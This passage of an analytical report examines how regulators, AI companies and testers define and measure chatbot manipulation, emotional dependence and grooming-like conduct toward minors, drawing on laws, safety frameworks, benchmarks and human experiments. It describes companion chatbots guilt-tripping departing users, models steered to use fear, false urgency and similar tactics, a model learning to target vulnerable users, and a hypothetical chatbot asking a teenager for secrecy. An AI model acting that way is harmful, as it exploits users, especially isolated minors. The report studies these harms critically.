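| Falsely claims that a discount ends tonight, and the user ignores it | Yes | No | No |
| Makes the same false claim, and the user takes out a loan they can't repay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses invented statistics to frighten the user into seeing a doctor, who finds a tumor early | Yes | Yes | No |

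A test for tactics counts three of these cases, a test for changed behavior counts a different set of three, and a test for damage counts only the loan.

Counting changed beliefs is a poor way to detect manipulation, because honest arguments change beliefs too. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments in which the persuasiveness of AI replies depended mainly on how much factual information they contained. A test that measured only belief change could therefore rate the most informative model as the most manipulative.

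No ethics board would let researchers cause people serious losses in order to measure them, so a test for damage before release has to use something milder. Manipulative tactics are easier to measure because a classifier needs only the transcript.

### Official definitions

As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI that uses "subliminal techniques" or exploits people's vulnerabilities, but only when this causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". They class this definition as mainly outcome-based, although the ban requires both a technique and a harm.

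Developers of powerful general-purpose models can also sign the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission accepts as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

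A lonely 15-year-old is neither, but other provisions of the Code could apply. Signatories must look for risks beyond the four, and the Code suggests public mental health as one example. If a model contributes to serious harm to even one person's mental health, the company must report it within 15 days of learning that the model was involved. The Code can therefore cover an individual user, though mostly after the harm has happened.

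Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also requires that the change be likely to cause extra harm "at severe scale". It classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm.

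Google describes this threshold as exploratory. In April 2026 it introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons and misaligned models, but not manipulation.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, explaining that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of the problems need systemic or societal solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

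OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. It may fail on severity, since someone could manipulate an election without killing or gravely injuring thousands of people. It may also fail on measurability. A safety researcher from outside the company, who asked not to be named, told Fortune that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical or biological attack.

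If measurement were the only obstacle, OpenAI could have put persuasion in "Research Categories", which the same revision created partly for capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even listed there. Another critic told Fortune that the downgrade was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive.

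The revised framework mentions continuing research on the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of OpenAI's models, including their effects on emotional wellbeing. But a model no longer has to stay below a persuasion threshold to be released.

### Pressure from the product itself

| Definition | Who manipulates | What must happen | Whom it must affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | The AI system | A banned technique, plus actual or likely significant harm | No minimum number of people |
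| EU Code of Practice | Mainly people using the model | Strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Google's threshold | Someone misusing the model | Systematic and substantial change, with severe harm likely | People in "high stakes contexts" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | – | Not tracked since April 2025 | – |

Apart from the ban, these definitions mostly concern a third party who uses AI to influence many people. When a companion app makes its user feel guilty for leaving, there may be no third party. The company may have instructed the chatbot to do this, or the chatbot may have learned it in training, as Williams and colleagues' model learned from simulated users' feedback to manipulate them.

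The focus on large-scale influence is reasonable, because most of these documents are about severe risks and a propaganda campaign can affect an entire country. But small pressures on individual users also add up. If a million users each stay ten minutes longer than they wanted to one night, they lose about 167,000 hours in total. Washington State's law on companion chatbots, which lists manipulative engagement techniques, comes much closer to addressing this problem than the severe-risk frameworks do.

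### How companies read the Code in 2026

The Commission's AI Office chairs a taskforce of the companies that signed the Code. In March 2026 the taskforce discussed how to identify scenarios for harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. On July 17 the AI Office raised the idea of complementing pre-release tests with data from real-world use, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

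OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, keeps the Code's phrase about the strategic distortion of human behavior, but its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It leaves out the Code's references to personalized targeting and multi-turn interactions, which apply most directly to a companion chatbot.

The document sets three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, because investigators can look for coordinated accounts and repeated messages. Pressure from a companion chatbot would appear in ordinary private chats, where monitors would find it only if someone had defined a label for it.

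Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its compliance framework covers harmful manipulation. The thresholds in its voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not manipulation. Both companies therefore address manipulation in the documents they wrote for regulators but not in their voluntary thresholds. Regulation seems to have widened the definition of harm in this case, which suggests that legal caution does not always narrow it.

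Google, by contrast, tests for manipulation before release and includes human participants in its testing. Akbulut and colleagues' paper describes the methods behind the manipulation results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Testing the chatbot's tactics

A goodbye is a useful moment to test whether a chatbot pressures users, because the user has just said they want to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a GPT model play the user on six companion apps, including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. After the chatbot replied four times, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded its reply. They collected 1,200 of these replies, 200 from each app.

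Two people sorted the answers by hand and identified six manipulative tactics. In one, the chatbot implies that the user is hurting it by leaving. In another, it asks questions to pressure the user into replying, and in a third it carries on as if the user had never said goodbye.

This method defines manipulation by process. No real person received these answers, so this part of the research measures what the apps do and cannot show whether anyone stayed longer. Some cases are also ambiguous, since a friend might answer a goodbye with "What are you doing tomorrow?", and a coder has to decide whether the same question from a chatbot is pressure or politeness. But De Freitas and colleagues built their categories from the answers, so they could find tactics an existing taxonomy might have missed.

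A sample of 200 answers is large enough for a rough comparison of apps. The margin of error on one app's rate is at most about seven percentage points, so a difference between 10% and 30% would be clear, but one between 10% and 13% would not.

*DarkBench* (2025) tests language models for "dark patterns", a software design term for features that steer users toward choices they would not otherwise make. Kran and colleagues described six, including sneaking, sycophancy and user retention. They wrote prompts to provoke each pattern and had language models generate more, for a total of 660. They gave the prompts to 14 models and used other models to judge the replies, with human reviewers checking samples.

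Like ImpactBench, *DarkBench* is a stress test, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter these patterns. It also gives each model only the text of the prompt, so if a companion company instructs its chatbot to keep users talking, the benchmark will not detect the effect. De Freitas and colleagues tested finished apps, so their results include the effect of any such instructions.

Newer benchmarks simulate longer conversations. OpenDeception, for example, has AI agents play both sides. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation involves two parties and succeeds only if a real person changes their mind, so tests with simulated users can't show whether it succeeded.

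### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

To measure both tactics and effects, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, and all used Gemini 3 Pro. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

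- **Explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- **Control:** participants read cards with one-sided arguments and did not talk to a model.

Conversations lasted at least five turns. Afterward, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US). In finance, they could invest a bonus or ask to speak to an adviser, and in health, they could give up some of their bonus to try a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

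A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- disparaging an out-group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, when nobody had asked the model to use them. The researchers checked the judging model against 5,401 annotations, but applying the categories still requires judgment. For example, an accurate warning can be frightening without being manipulative.

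The made-up companion chatbot would do fairly well if judged by this list. Its six claims that only it understands the 15-year-old might count as creating doubt about the teenager's surroundings. Its three requests for secrecy match none of the eight tactics.

The table below gives the statistically significant differences in outcomes, combining the three countries.

| Domain | Belief strengthened | Belief reversed | Agreed to a petition or advice | Committed money |
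|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI conditions above cards | Both AI conditions above cards | Both AI conditions above cards | None |
| Finance | Explicit above non-explicit, and both above cards | Both AI conditions above cards | None | Both AI conditions above cards |
| Health | Non-explicit below cards | Explicit above the other two | None | None |

### Whether manipulative tactics work

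In the policy studies, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often under explicit steering as under non-explicit steering, but outcomes did not differ significantly between the two. The explicitly steered model would therefore score much worse on a test based on tactics but about the same on a test based on changed beliefs. The result also suggests that most of the persuasion came from ordinary one-sided argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't distinguish manipulation from persuasion by reasons.

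The other two domains give some evidence that tactics help. Explicit steering strengthened more people's beliefs in finance and reversed more people's beliefs in health. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they don't know how often the model used them as instructed in finance and health.

They also compared individual policy conversations. People were less likely to move toward the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it had disparaged an out-group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. The researchers did not correct for testing many combinations, so some of the correlations could be chance.

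The propensity to manipulate therefore did not consistently predict success. This is a problem for Ibrahim and colleagues' idea of first linking a model's behavior to its effects in experiments, then using the behavior as an easily measured proxy. The total number of tactics looks like a poor proxy for changed minds, although counts of particular tactics might be better. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning tactics, so that some participants hear an argument with a guilt appeal and others hear the same argument without it. Counting tactics is still worthwhile for anyone who thinks that trying to manipulate people is wrong even when it fails.

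### From the laboratory to real use

Several features of the experiments probably made people easier to influence than in ordinary life. Participants in the policy studies could not leave the browser window to check whether the charity was real. Few people have firm views on a supplement they have just heard of. The sums were small, and the researchers measured beliefs and actions immediately after the conversation, when any effect is likely to be strongest.

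Other features of the study probably made the model less influential. Participants talked for a few minutes with a model they had no history with, whereas a companion chatbot may have stored a user's fears and can bring them up over months. Akbulut and colleagues did not study companionship, romance or mental health, and they leave highly personalized manipulation of vulnerable people to future work. Their results therefore don't set an upper limit on how much a companion app could manipulate a lonely teenager.

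The effects also varied by country, with results for India differing significantly from those for the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or commit money, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs, so measuring opinions alone would have been misleading. In health, the AI's effect may have looked weak partly because the control cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive.

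Testing with simulated users is also unreliable. In simulated policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people, so a company that tested only with simulated users might overestimate how often its model manipulates.

The Code of Practice requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results are a reasonable guide to how a model behaves outside the test. One way to check this for manipulation is a live trial, which companies already use to measure engagement. If an app pressures users who say goodbye, its developer could remove the pressure for a randomly chosen half of them. A week later, the developer could ask everyone whether they were glad they had spent the time. It would need to ask because it couldn't tell from the number of minutes alone whether people had enjoyed the conversation or had felt unable to leave.

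## Grooming-like conduct and the limits of a CSAM definition

The made-up companion chatbot tells a lonely 15-year-old that nobody else understands them and asks them to keep the conversations secret. If an adult did this, most parents would suspect grooming, the process by which an offender prepares a child for sexual abuse. But the child-safety rules with the strongest legal backing cover child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and none of the chatbot's nine troubling replies comes close to breaking them.

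### What the law covers

US federal law defines child pornography, its term for CSAM, as a visual depiction of someone under 18 engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and a separate law covers obscene drawings and cartoons. The definition does not cover text, so prosecutors can bring a case over a written story only under general obscenity law, where the case is harder to prove.

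British law is similar. The Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making or distributing indecent photographs of anyone under 18. The ban also covers "pseudo-photographs", which can include realistic AI images. A 2009 law bans possessing certain drawings and other non-photographic images. Some text is illegal too, such as manuals on how to abuse children.

Both countries treat conversations under separate crimes that depend on the person's intent. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly entice a minor into illegal sexual activity. In England and Wales, an adult commits a crime by sending a sexual message to a child under 16 for sexual gratification. Neither law makes a request for secrecy a crime in itself.

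An American online service that learns of apparent CSAM must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Since 2024, services have also had to report apparent enticement, but they don't have to search for either. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is more demanding, requiring the services it covers to assess and reduce the risk of both CSAM and grooming. But Parliament wrote it mainly for services where users see one another's content, so it might not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time.

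### Why CSAM has strong tools

CSAM is the clearest case of content harm. Once someone has confirmed that an image is illegal, other companies can reuse that decision through perceptual hashing. Software reduces the image to a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Services compare the fingerprint of each upload with a shared list and flag close matches.

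Matching can't find new images, and AI can produce any number of them, so companies also need classifiers. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that until recently platforms relied on fewer than a handful, all of them opaque. OpenAI released another on November 16, 2026, free to vetted organizations, and published an evaluation with it. Rodriguez and colleagues call this a rare step in a field where developers had resisted publishing evidence that their tools work.

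OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100. Precision would rise from 10% to about 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. Reviewers for fal, an early partner, checked the high-confidence flags and confirmed 72% as previously unknown CSAM.

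The classifier is part of a larger system. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a program in which companies share warning signs of child exploitation across platforms. Organizations that want the classifier must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes a free tool for doing both. In 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other companies pledged to keep CSAM out of their training data and to test their models for it.

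Little of this exists for grooming-like conduct. A chatbot's request for secrecy is worded differently each time, so a list of fingerprints would be useless. The CyberTipline would have no suspect to pass to the police. And a model trained on other categories may not recognize control or manipulation at all, as the results for existing classifiers showed.

### Tests that could break the law

If red-teamers prompt an image generator for CSAM and it produces it, they have created and possess an illegal image, and good intentions are generally no defense. US federal law offers a narrow defense to a person who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. That might help someone who comes across an image by accident, but not a team that plans to run thousands of prompts.

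In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. It would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate CSAM. The United States had no equivalent then. A Senate bill introduced that year, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would limit the liability of developers who screen their training data for CSAM, but screening data is different from testing a finished model.

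These restrictions mostly concern images. An adult can open an account as a 13-year-old and see whether a chatbot asks them to hide the chats from their parents, and advocacy groups have done this with little more than a subscription. Grooming-like conduct is therefore fairly easy to red-team, but there are very few tools for it, while CSAM has some of the best tools despite being one of the hardest harms to red-team. This counts against the rival explanation that definitions omit harms because they are hard to measure. Most label sets omit a chatbot's request that a child keep a secret, even though it is easy to spot in a transcript.

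### Which stages of grooming a rule would catch

Child-protection researchers usually describe grooming as a series of stages, though offenders may skip some or go through them in a different order. The table compares these stages with two common rules, one against CSAM and one against sexually explicit content involving minors.

| Stage | What the offender does | CSAM rule | Explicit-content rule | The made-up chatbot |
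|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Chooses a child who seems lonely or poorly supervised | No | No | The teenager came to it |
| Access and isolation | Gets the child alone and weakens other ties | No | No | Claims that it alone understands (6 replies) |
| Trust | Offers attention, gifts or a special bond | No | No | The same 6 replies |
| Desensitization | Gradually introduces sexual subjects or touch | Only if there are images | Only once the content is explicit | Absent |
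| Keeping control | Uses secrecy, guilt or threats so that the child won't tell | Only if there are images | No | Asks for secrecy (3 replies) |

Both rules apply late in the process, if at all. This is a serious weakness with human offenders, because the purpose of recognizing grooming is to stop it before abuse happens. With a chatbot, all of the harm may occur in the early stages.

One reason to set the rule late is that good teachers and coaches also pay attention to lonely children and earn their trust, and people often recognize grooming only once they know the outcome. A rule that flagged every expression of warmth toward a teenager would be unworkable. Secrecy and isolation are better things to label than warmth, since a responsible adult seldom needs a child to hide a friendship from their parents.

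### Meta's content standards

Meta's internal chatbot rules set the limit at explicit content. In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Horwitz described the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which was more than 200 pages long. It permitted Meta's chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to praise a child's attractiveness. It prohibited them from describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay or describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

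This line falls in the middle of the desensitization stage in the table. Under the rule, everything before the line was acceptable, including some of what parents would regard as desensitization. The age limit narrowed the rule further, since the passage about desirability mentioned only children under 13, although CSAM law in both countries protects everyone under 18.

Horwitz reports that the document defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. An annotator who followed it would have marked a romantic reply to a 14-year-old as acceptable, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn to let similar replies through. The document did say that the standards were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" outputs, but an acceptable reply gets the same label whether it is ideal or barely tolerable.

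Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which he said prohibit both content that sexualizes children and sexualized roleplay between adults and minors. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and Stone acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. If his account is right, the instructions that people worked from used a looser definition than Meta's policies did, and the looser definition is the one that matters for measurement.

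It is unclear how far the looser definition spread. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that September, Markey (2025), a US senator, asked whether Meta had used the standards at any point in red teaming and whether its red-teamers had access to them. This matters because a red-teamer who had read the standards might have seen a romantic reply to a child and not recorded it.

Within weeks of the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, reported that Meta contractors had also used fake teen accounts to test the competing chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI.

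### Fifty hours on Character.AI

ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative used a wider definition in their 2025 study of Character.AI. Of the 669 harmful instances they counted, 296 (44%, or about six an hour) fell under "grooming and sexual exploitation", the largest of five categories. Another 173 fell under emotional manipulation and addiction.

These were written conversations, so US law would not treat any of the 296 as CSAM. A rule against explicit content would have caught some of them, but the published total does not show how many, because the category combines grooming and sexual exploitation. A request for secrecy and a sexual roleplay each count as one instance. Separate counts would have been more useful, since a company could stop the sexual roleplay with an ordinary content filter and still have the requests for secrecy.

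Both groups campaign for tougher rules on technology companies, which is a reason for some caution about their counts. It is harder to dispute that the behavior occurs, because a tester's motives don't change whether a chatbot told a child account to hide a relationship from the child's parents.

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended chats with its characters. A ban like this avoids having to define grooming-like conduct, since the company no longer has to decide which conversations with children are acceptable, but it still has to know which users are children.

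### The ChatGPT for Teens assessment

OpenAI chose to adapt its chatbot for teenagers rather than exclude them. On August 18, 2026, it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings that it turns on for users aged 13 to 17. With these users, the chatbot must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings. These rules cover a far wider range of harm than a definition limited to CSAM.

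Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that rates media for families, tested whether the product lived up to it. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a report from the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" on October 7. The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, mostly on accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds. They repeated the same prompts so they could compare the two periods, though OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model in between.

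ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay in both periods, stated its boundary and changed the subject. When a tester confessed to a crush, it declined kindly. But when messages assumed that ChatGPT was already the user's partner, it answered in that role in several cases. The protection therefore seems to have depended partly on how openly a user asked for romance.

The limits on friend-like talk did much worse. The testers used 168 prompts about topics such as friendship and growing up, and most answers were practically the same after the launch as before. ChatGPT still described its own preferences and fears, sometimes with a disclaimer. When a tester said their friends thought they were talking to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person,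 such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

This is still very different from grooming, because an offender tries to separate a child from other adults, while ChatGPT usually directed users to other adults in a crisis. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers to these prompts included each kind of help.

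| Included in the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the fourth row. Telling a teenager to talk to their mother does not count as a referral under the institute's definition. If it did, the score would be at least 94% and would have gone up after the launch. The narrower definition is defensible, because a parent may not know what to do about psychosis and some parents are the problem. But the three-point fall in the fourth row is only about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The fall of about 20 prompts in hotline referrals is more convincing.

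In a milder case involving secrecy, one tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it and tell no one. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but it also recommended talking to an adult. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. Still, a chatbot that goes along with a teenager's wish for privacy is much less worrying than one that asks a teenager to keep secrets, and a teenager with a violent parent may have good reason to want privacy. Evaluators who label responses for "secrecy" would have to distinguish these cases.

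The assessment also splits grooming-like conduct across categories. The Youth AI Safety Institute has five "Red Lines" for severe harm, one of which combines grooming with sexual exploitation and synthetic media. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five, but not on that one. The assessment covered friend-like talk under a separate principle about human connection, where it rated ChatGPT "high risk". So even an organization that lists grooming as a severe harm treats it mainly as a sexual harm and assesses attachment separately.

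### Alerts, ages and OpenAI's reply

Parents might compensate for some of these gaps if they knew what was happening. ChatGPT can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's, but only about suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders. A chatbot that encouraged isolation would not trigger an alert. The testers also found the alerts unreliable for the harms they cover. The testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for up to an hour on more than a dozen new linked accounts and received no alert.

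OpenAI objected that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so the delay explains some of the missing alerts but probably not all. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after seeing a draft of the assessment, so parents would not have known about it either.

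Many parents will never link an account. Torney (2025), of Common Sense Media, told a US Senate committee that about seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, but only 37% of parents knew their teenager did.

The two sides also disagree about age detection. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, then talked about middle school and repeatedly gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but over seven days and about 1,000 prompts the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that age detection deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short. OpenAI adds some protections in the meantime, but two weeks is a long time for a child in distress.

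OpenAI said its larger-scale data show an increase in the crisis hotline information displayed to users under 18. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI counts how often the information appears, while the testers counted how often it appeared when their psychiatrists thought it should. ChatGPT could show more hotlines overall while missing more of the cases that need one. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in answer to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one.

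The institute is funded by philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it evaluates, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) identifies OpenAI as one of Common Sense Media's funders. If anything, this funding makes a bias against OpenAI less likely. A bigger weakness is that the institute did not calculate how well its scorers agreed. This omission matters more when scorers judge whether ChatGPT "talks like a friend" than when they check for a hotline number.

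### OpenAI's own tests for teenagers

OpenAI measured sexual content involving minors well before it measured attachment. In its October 2025 results, the August model scored 0.906 on the "sexual/minors" category, which means it failed about 9% of those hard cases. It failed about half of the new hard cases on emotional reliance. The October update brought both failure rates below 5%. The two sets of cases may differ in difficulty, but the August gap is what one would expect if a company had spent years working on the harm with a legal definition and had only just started on the other.

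The tests aimed at teenagers followed the same order. The first ones, in August 2026, covered self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. OpenAI added emotional reliance in September with GPT-6 Astra. It reported that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

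OpenAI reported progress on emotional reliance in the same month that outside testers found the same friend-like talk as before. Timing may be one reason, because OpenAI released Astra on September 3, partway through the testers' second round. The tests also measure different things.

| | OpenAI's under-18 tests | Youth AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What they test | The model | The finished product |
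| Prompts | Hard cases drawn from real use | Prompts written for the assessment |
| Teen protections | Always on | Depend on the account |
| Standard | OpenAI's teen policies | The institute's own principles |
| Comparison | The previous model | ChatGPT before the teen version |

The third row is probably the most important. OpenAI ran its tests with the protections for minors in place, so the scores describe how the model responds to users already identified as minors. A high score doesn't show that the model would protect the 13-year-old with an adult account. Neither organization reports a result for a chatbot that asks for secrecy unprompted, which is the part of the made-up case that looks most like grooming.

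### Whether a chatbot can groom

In ordinary use, grooming means being kind to a child in order to abuse them later. Without that aim, the same kindness would be innocent. A chatbot has no sexual desires and, as far as anyone can tell, no plan for what happens after the child trusts it. On this view, "grooming" is the wrong word for a chatbot's conduct. It could also mislead moderators who investigate grooming, because they would look for an adult to report to the police and not find one.

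People who still call this conduct grooming can reply that a child experiences the conduct, not the motive. A 15-year-old who hides a relationship from their parents loses the same protection whether the other party is a person or a program. They may also learn that special friendships are secret, which would make them easier for a human offender to approach. That is plausible, but neither ParentsTogether Action nor the Youth AI Safety Institute tested it.

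Training can also produce behavior that looks purposeful. The model in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to pick out the few users who would reward harmful replies. This resembles an offender choosing a vulnerable child, though nobody intended it. If a companion app rewards its chatbot for long conversations, and isolated teenagers talk the longest, training could favor replies that keep them isolated.

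Sometimes a person does intend the conduct. Many companion services let users write the instructions for a character, and an adult could design one to be secretive with children. The transcript might look identical to one from a chatbot that learned this behavior in training, but the company needs to investigate the person who wrote the character in the first case and retrain the model in the second.

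"Grooming-like conduct" is a clumsy phrase, but it lets a company write a label without settling these questions. An annotator can tell from reading a reply whether it asks a minor to hide the conversation from a parent or disparages the minor's friends. Testers already treat manipulation this way, and so does Washington State's law on companion chatbots. Under such a label, the three requests for secrecy would count as violations on the day the chatbot made them, without anyone first having to prove intent.

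## The costs of a wider definition and ways to revise one

A rule against asking children to keep secrets would add one fairly precise category to a company's definition of harm. Rules against emotional dependence or manipulation are harder to write and apply, and there is a good case for leaving them out.

Annotators will probably agree more often about a narrow rule, and a user banned under one can see what they did wrong and appeal. Safety teams also have limited time, which they should arguably spend on harms that kill people. A company that polices dependence also has to decide what a healthy relationship looks like for hundreds of millions of people.

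### Whether raters agree

Clinicians who scored ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. OpenAI gives one range for mental health, emotional reliance and suicide together, so outsiders can't tell whether clinicians found emotional reliance harder to judge than the other two.

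Some of that agreement is luck. A common correction is:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two clinicians agree on 75% of replies. If each marks half of the replies undesirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and the score corrected for chance is 0.5. If each marks 80% undesirable, chance would produce 68% agreement, and the corrected score falls to 0.22.

Raw agreement on established categories can mislead in the same way. Two annotators for *AnimalFarm* (2026) agreed on 96% of their labels for hateful images, but their corrected score was 0.56 because one label was much more common than the other. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's judgments of harmful counseling with those of two experts and found raw agreement of 78% to 87% but corrected scores of 0.33 to 0.39.

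Several other studies, like *AnimalFarm*, report Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians rate how chatbots handled simulated users, some of them suicidal. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians did something similar for teenagers' mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to mental health prompts. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) measured agreement on the harmfulness of models' responses to red-team attacks.

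| Study | What people rated | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Harmfulness of responses to attacks | 0.80 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Handling of suicide risk | 0.77 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Signs of emotional overreliance | 0.73 (median) |
| *AnimalFarm* | Hateful images | 0.56 |
| *SAFE-Teen* | Handling of teenagers' mental health | 0.55 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Safety and quality of mental health replies | 0.15 |

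Annotators do not clearly agree more about established categories of harm than about newer ones. They agreed more about overreliance than about hateful images, and the studies that cover suicide include one with high agreement and the one with the lowest. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that might support suicidal thoughts than about replies concerning ADHD.

The rating instructions probably explain much of the difference. Bentley and colleagues gave clinicians a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one direct question about safety. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists scored broad qualities, such as empathy, from 1 to 5. The choice of raters matters too. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians all worked for the company that developed the test, while Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches. Nguyen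 and colleagues' coders were co-authors, so outside annotators might agree less.

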